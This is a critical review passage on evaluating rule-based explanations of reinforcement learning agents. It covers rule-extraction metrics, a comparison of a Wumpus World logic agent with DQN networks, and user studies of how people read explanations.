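The syntactic and semantic distances both compare two rule sets. B₁ and B₂ contain the bodies (complete lists of conditions) of their rules for action a. D₁ and D₂ contain the atoms that the rule sets derive in state s. Veronese and colleagues average the syntactic distance over actions and the semantic distance over states to get overall figures.

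Suppose a recording has ten steps. In two of them the agent stands at the locked door with the key and toggles. In the other eight the cell ahead is clear, and the agent steps forward five times and turns left three times. Two rule sets for this agent differ in one condition:

```
Set 1:   toggle  ← facing_door ∧ locked_door
         forward ← facing_clear

Set 2:   toggle  ← facing_door ∧ carrying_key
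         forward ← facing_clear
```

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rates, set 1 | `toggle` 2 ÷ 2, `forward` 5 ÷ 5, `left` 0 ÷ 3 | 100%, 100%, 0% |
| Coverage of `locked_door`, set 1 | 1 of 3 conditions | 33% |
| Syntactic distance | `toggle` 1 − 0 ÷ 2, `forward` 1 − 1 ÷ 1 | 1 and 0, average 0.5 |
| Semantic distance, recorded states | Both sets always derive the same action | 0 |
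| Semantic distance, locked door without the key | Only set 1 derives `toggle`: 1 − 0 ÷ 1 | 1 |

(The average syntactic distance leaves out `left`, because neither set has a rule for it and the formula gives 0 ÷ 0.)

The activation rate for `forward` is 100%, even though the rules also derive `forward` in the three steps where the agent turned left, because the rate doesn't count wrongly derived actions. Rules without any conditions, which derive every action in every state, would also score 100%. Veronese and colleagues write that one can add the rates of the actions to evaluate a whole rule set. The total here is 200%, although the rules predict the agent's action correctly in only seven of the ten steps.

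Feature coverage measures how often a feature appears in the rules, not how much it affects their decisions. In Garrido-Merchán's eight-rule list for the key-and-door scene, `carrying_key` is one of eight conditions, so its coverage is 12.5%. But it appears only in rule 3, which could be removed without changing any decision.

Syntactic distance is strict, because two bodies count as entirely different if one requires a shelf within one cell and the other within two. Semantic distance is more informative, but it depends on the states someone chooses, as the last two rows of the table show. The example also counts only actions, whereas the printed definition uses complete answer sets, which normally include the atoms that describe the state. If ten such atoms appeared in both sets, two rule sets that each derived a different action would be only 1 − 10 ÷ 12 = 0.17 apart.

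### Results on three tasks

Veronese and colleagues applied the measures to rules from several stages of training. In Intersection, a simulated car crosses a junction among other vehicles and can slow down, speed up or keep its speed. In the warehouse, two agents deliver shelves. In Simple Adversary, two "good" agents guard one of two landmarks from an adversary that doesn't know which one they are guarding.

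| Measure | Intersection | Warehouse | Simple Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | High for slowing down and speeding up, lower for keeping speed | From about 8% to almost 30% for all rules; loading improved most | Rose for all the good agents' actions; fell to zero for the adversary's vertical moves |
| Feature coverage | Mostly distances and crossing vehicles | Shelves became more prominent; goal cells fell from 25% to 20% | Similar for most predicates, highest for the opponent's position |
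| Distances | Later rules moved slowly closer to the final ones | Semantic distance between the two agents fell, syntactic distance hardly did | Semantic distance was high between opponents and nearly as high between partners |

The warehouse figure is low even as a share of all steps. The definition also allows it to be a sum over four actions, in which case the average rate per action is only about 7%. It is also unclear what kind of agent produced the Intersection results. The text describes a deep network, but the captions describe a simple tabular learner, which would have no network to explain.

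Separate rates for each action are more useful than the total rate because they show which rules deserve some trust. Veronese and colleagues tested rules from a warehouse with 32 shelves on recordings from one with 80. The rates generally fell, but the rate for loading stayed high, so the researchers suggest reusing the loading rules in harder versions of the task.

Their explanation of why the adversary stopped moving vertically is less convincing. They say the landmarks are often almost level with each other. But the landmarks have random positions in a square, so they should line up vertically just as often.

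They also infer from the large distance between the two good agents' rules that the agents learned complementary strategies, each covering a different landmark. That's plausible, but poor descriptions of two similar agents could also be far apart. Learning two rule sets from separate recordings of the same agent and measuring the distance between them would provide a baseline. The distance between the two agents' rules would be evidence of a difference between the agents only if it were larger than that baseline.

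In a further test, Veronese and colleagues scrambled the values inside one predicate at a time, for example by changing "carrying a good shelf" to "carrying a bad shelf", and recalculated the activation rate. In the warehouse, the rate fell most when they scrambled what the agent carries or where the good shelves are, and least when they scrambled the other agent's position. This is better evidence of a predicate's importance than counting how often it appears. But only the rules receive the scrambled values, so the test can't show which features the network uses.

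### A logic agent and three networks

*Interpreting Deep Q-Networks* (Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues, 2024) compared a hand-written logic agent with three networks in a version of Wumpus World. The agent must find gold on a 4×4 grid and bring it back to the entrance without meeting the wumpus or falling into one of three pits. It notices a stench in cells next to the wumpus, a breeze in cells next to a pit and a glitter in the cell with the gold.

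The logic agent is a Prolog program that records what it has learned about each cell and prefers cells it can prove safe. The researchers trained the basic network with DQN. The "explorative" one got larger rewards for visiting new cells, and the third also received maps of past stenches, breezes and walls. The researchers recorded each agent's decisions, fitted a decision tree to them, and turned every path through the tree into a rule. They counted two rules as matching if the Jaccard similarity of their conditions (the number of shared conditions divided by the number of distinct conditions across both rules) was at least 0.6.

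| Agent | Games won | Games survived | Rules | Matched with logic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic agent | 50.8% | 100% | 9 | |
| Basic network | 31.5% | 71.7% | 12 | 4 |
| Explorative network | 38.0% | 79.0% | 12 | 5 |
| Network with memory | 45.2% | 85.2% | 13 | 7 |

Pawlicki and colleagues conclude that the agents perform similarly but use largely different rules. This overstates how similar their performance is, since the logic agent won 61% more games than the basic network. The agents also fail differently. The logic agent never dies, but in about half the games it runs out of cells it can prove safe and walks back and forth until time is up.

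The difference between the rules is harder to judge, because wording is a poor guide to behaviour. The logic agent's tree has this rule:

```
grab ← ¬bump ∧ breeze ∧ glitter
```

The explorative network's tree has two rules that cover the same situation:

```
grab ← breeze ∧ stench ∧ glitter
grab ← breeze ∧ ¬stench ∧ glitter
```

Together, the lower two rules mean "grab if there is a breeze and a glitter", whether or not there is a stench. Each shares two of four conditions with the logic agent's rule, so its similarity is 0.5 and neither counts as a match, although all three rules have the agent pick up the gold when it sees it.

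Rules with similar conditions can also choose different actions. At the entrance, with no gold and no breeze, the logic agent's rule is to turn and the explorative network's is to move forward. These rules share three of four conditions, which gives a similarity of 0.75 because the published formula doesn't include the action. The published counts of matches for the three networks are 4, 5 and 7. Recounting from the printed rules gives 4, 5 and 6 if the actions must agree, and 5, 6 and 7 if they needn't, so the published counts fit neither version exactly.

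Pawlicki and colleagues write that better-matched rules go hand in hand with better performance. That is true of the three networks on the 4×4 grid, but their own tests on larger grids point the other way:

| Grid | Matched rules, network with memory | Games won by network | Games won by logic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 7 of 15 | 43.7% | 50.0% |
| 5×5 | 12 of 16 | 27.6% | 55.6% |
| 6×6 | 15 of 17 | 19.4% | 60.5% |
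| 7×7 | 16 of 17 | 15.2% | 64.4% |

By the largest grid almost every rule matches, while the gap in games won has grown from 6 percentage points to 49.

The trees are probably the main reason. Each predicts only about 70% of its agent's decisions on held-out data. Two trees that are each wrong in 30% of states could disagree in up to 60% of states even if the agents behind them were identical. The logic agent's tree also received only the agent's current perceptions, not its stored knowledge of safe cells, on which most of its moves depend. The tree's rules therefore describe a much simpler agent than the one that played. Pawlicki and colleagues acknowledge that extracted rules are "a partial and potentially biased snapshot" of a network's policy.

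One could find out whether the agents behave alike without using the trees, by giving all four the same histories of observations and comparing their actions.

### Studies of people reading explanations

About twenty of the systems in this reference produce rules, formulas or graphs for people to read. Researchers tested the output of at least three on users. Boggess and colleagues found that their answers to questions about teams of agents improved users' performance and satisfaction. Verma and colleagues found that people reasoned more easily with their descriptions of an agent's capabilities than with its basic actions. Kasenberg and colleagues asked people how intelligible their system's justifications were. Evaluations without users are more common. For example, Jabbari and colleagues evaluated SIA by its speed and by the improvements it made possible, such as a 25% higher reward for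 an agent that divides up network capacity.

Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested the kind of formula that Hayes and Shah's method produces. They gave 25 people 60 questions each, about highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game called chopsticks. Each question showed a situation and a statement of when the agent takes a certain action, and the participant had to decide whether the agent would take that action in that situation. Some of the agents behaved badly, such as a driver that merged left when there was a car on its left, so participants had to read the logic rather than rely on common sense.

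Hayes and Shah write explanations as a list of alternatives, each a group of conditions joined by "and", because many researchers assume that this form is the easiest to read. Booth and colleagues tested 25 participants and found that the form had no significant advantage in accuracy, speed or confidence. Participants answered 92.6% of the questions correctly and took 32.5 seconds on average. The subject matter affected all three measures, and longer formulas took more time and lowered confidence. When asked which connectives were hard, 23 participants named "none of".

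With 25 participants, a small advantage for one form could have gone unnoticed. Some of the positive findings are also weak. The researchers ran 18 tests, checking six properties of formulas against three measures, and three were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. The high accuracy also applies only to fairly short formulas, because the researchers dropped the two longest forms after people in pilot studies were unwilling to work through them.

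Most importantly, the questions were about the formulas. Someone could apply the extracted rules correctly and still mispredict the network's action wherever the rules disagree with the network.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies agents that follow hand-written plans based on beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) and don't learn from reward. A contrastive explanation answers "why this instead of that?" and leaves out what the two options have in common. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that Ann isn't in her office and that kitchen coffee is preferable to shop coffee. To explain why the agent didn't take a colleague's card, two parts are enough: its own card was available, and it prefers to use its own.

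Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people, who saw a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three scenarios. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received no explanations.

- *Trust* was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Without any explanation, trust lay in between and didn't differ significantly from either.
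- *Preferences* were mixed. People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, with no clear preference in the others.
- *Confidence* that the system had acted correctly was lower with full explanations than with none in two scenarios.

A long explanation can therefore leave people less confident than no explanation. But the study measured how much people trusted the systems and how well they felt they understood them. Both systems were trustworthy, so the study couldn't test whether the explanations would help people notice a faulty one.

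The closest recent test for agents trained by reinforcement learning is in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). To test "why not" explanations, the study showed participants a map on which a team had failed a task, along with the conditions it had violated, and asked them to predict what would happen on a second map. Across the types of question tested, participants performed better with the new explanations than with those of an earlier method, and rated them higher. The new explanations included how agents depend on each other and which conditions were uncertain, while the earlier ones covered each agent separately. The gain is therefore evidence for including that information, but not evidence that logical rules work better than other formats.

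Other studies use similar tasks for explanations that aren't rules. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants predicted an agent's plan in a strategy game. One question had eight possible answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% in the study by Booth and colleagues. One group could look back at earlier states of the game, while the other saw a graph of causes instead. A difference between the groups would show which source is more useful, but not how much the graph would help someone who already has the history.

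*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) reports an experiment in which 100 people tried to identify an agent's goal from different kinds of explanation. With SARFA, a method that highlights the parts of the input that matter most to a network's choice, participants consistently mistook one goal for another. Asking them only whether the explanations were clear might not have revealed this.
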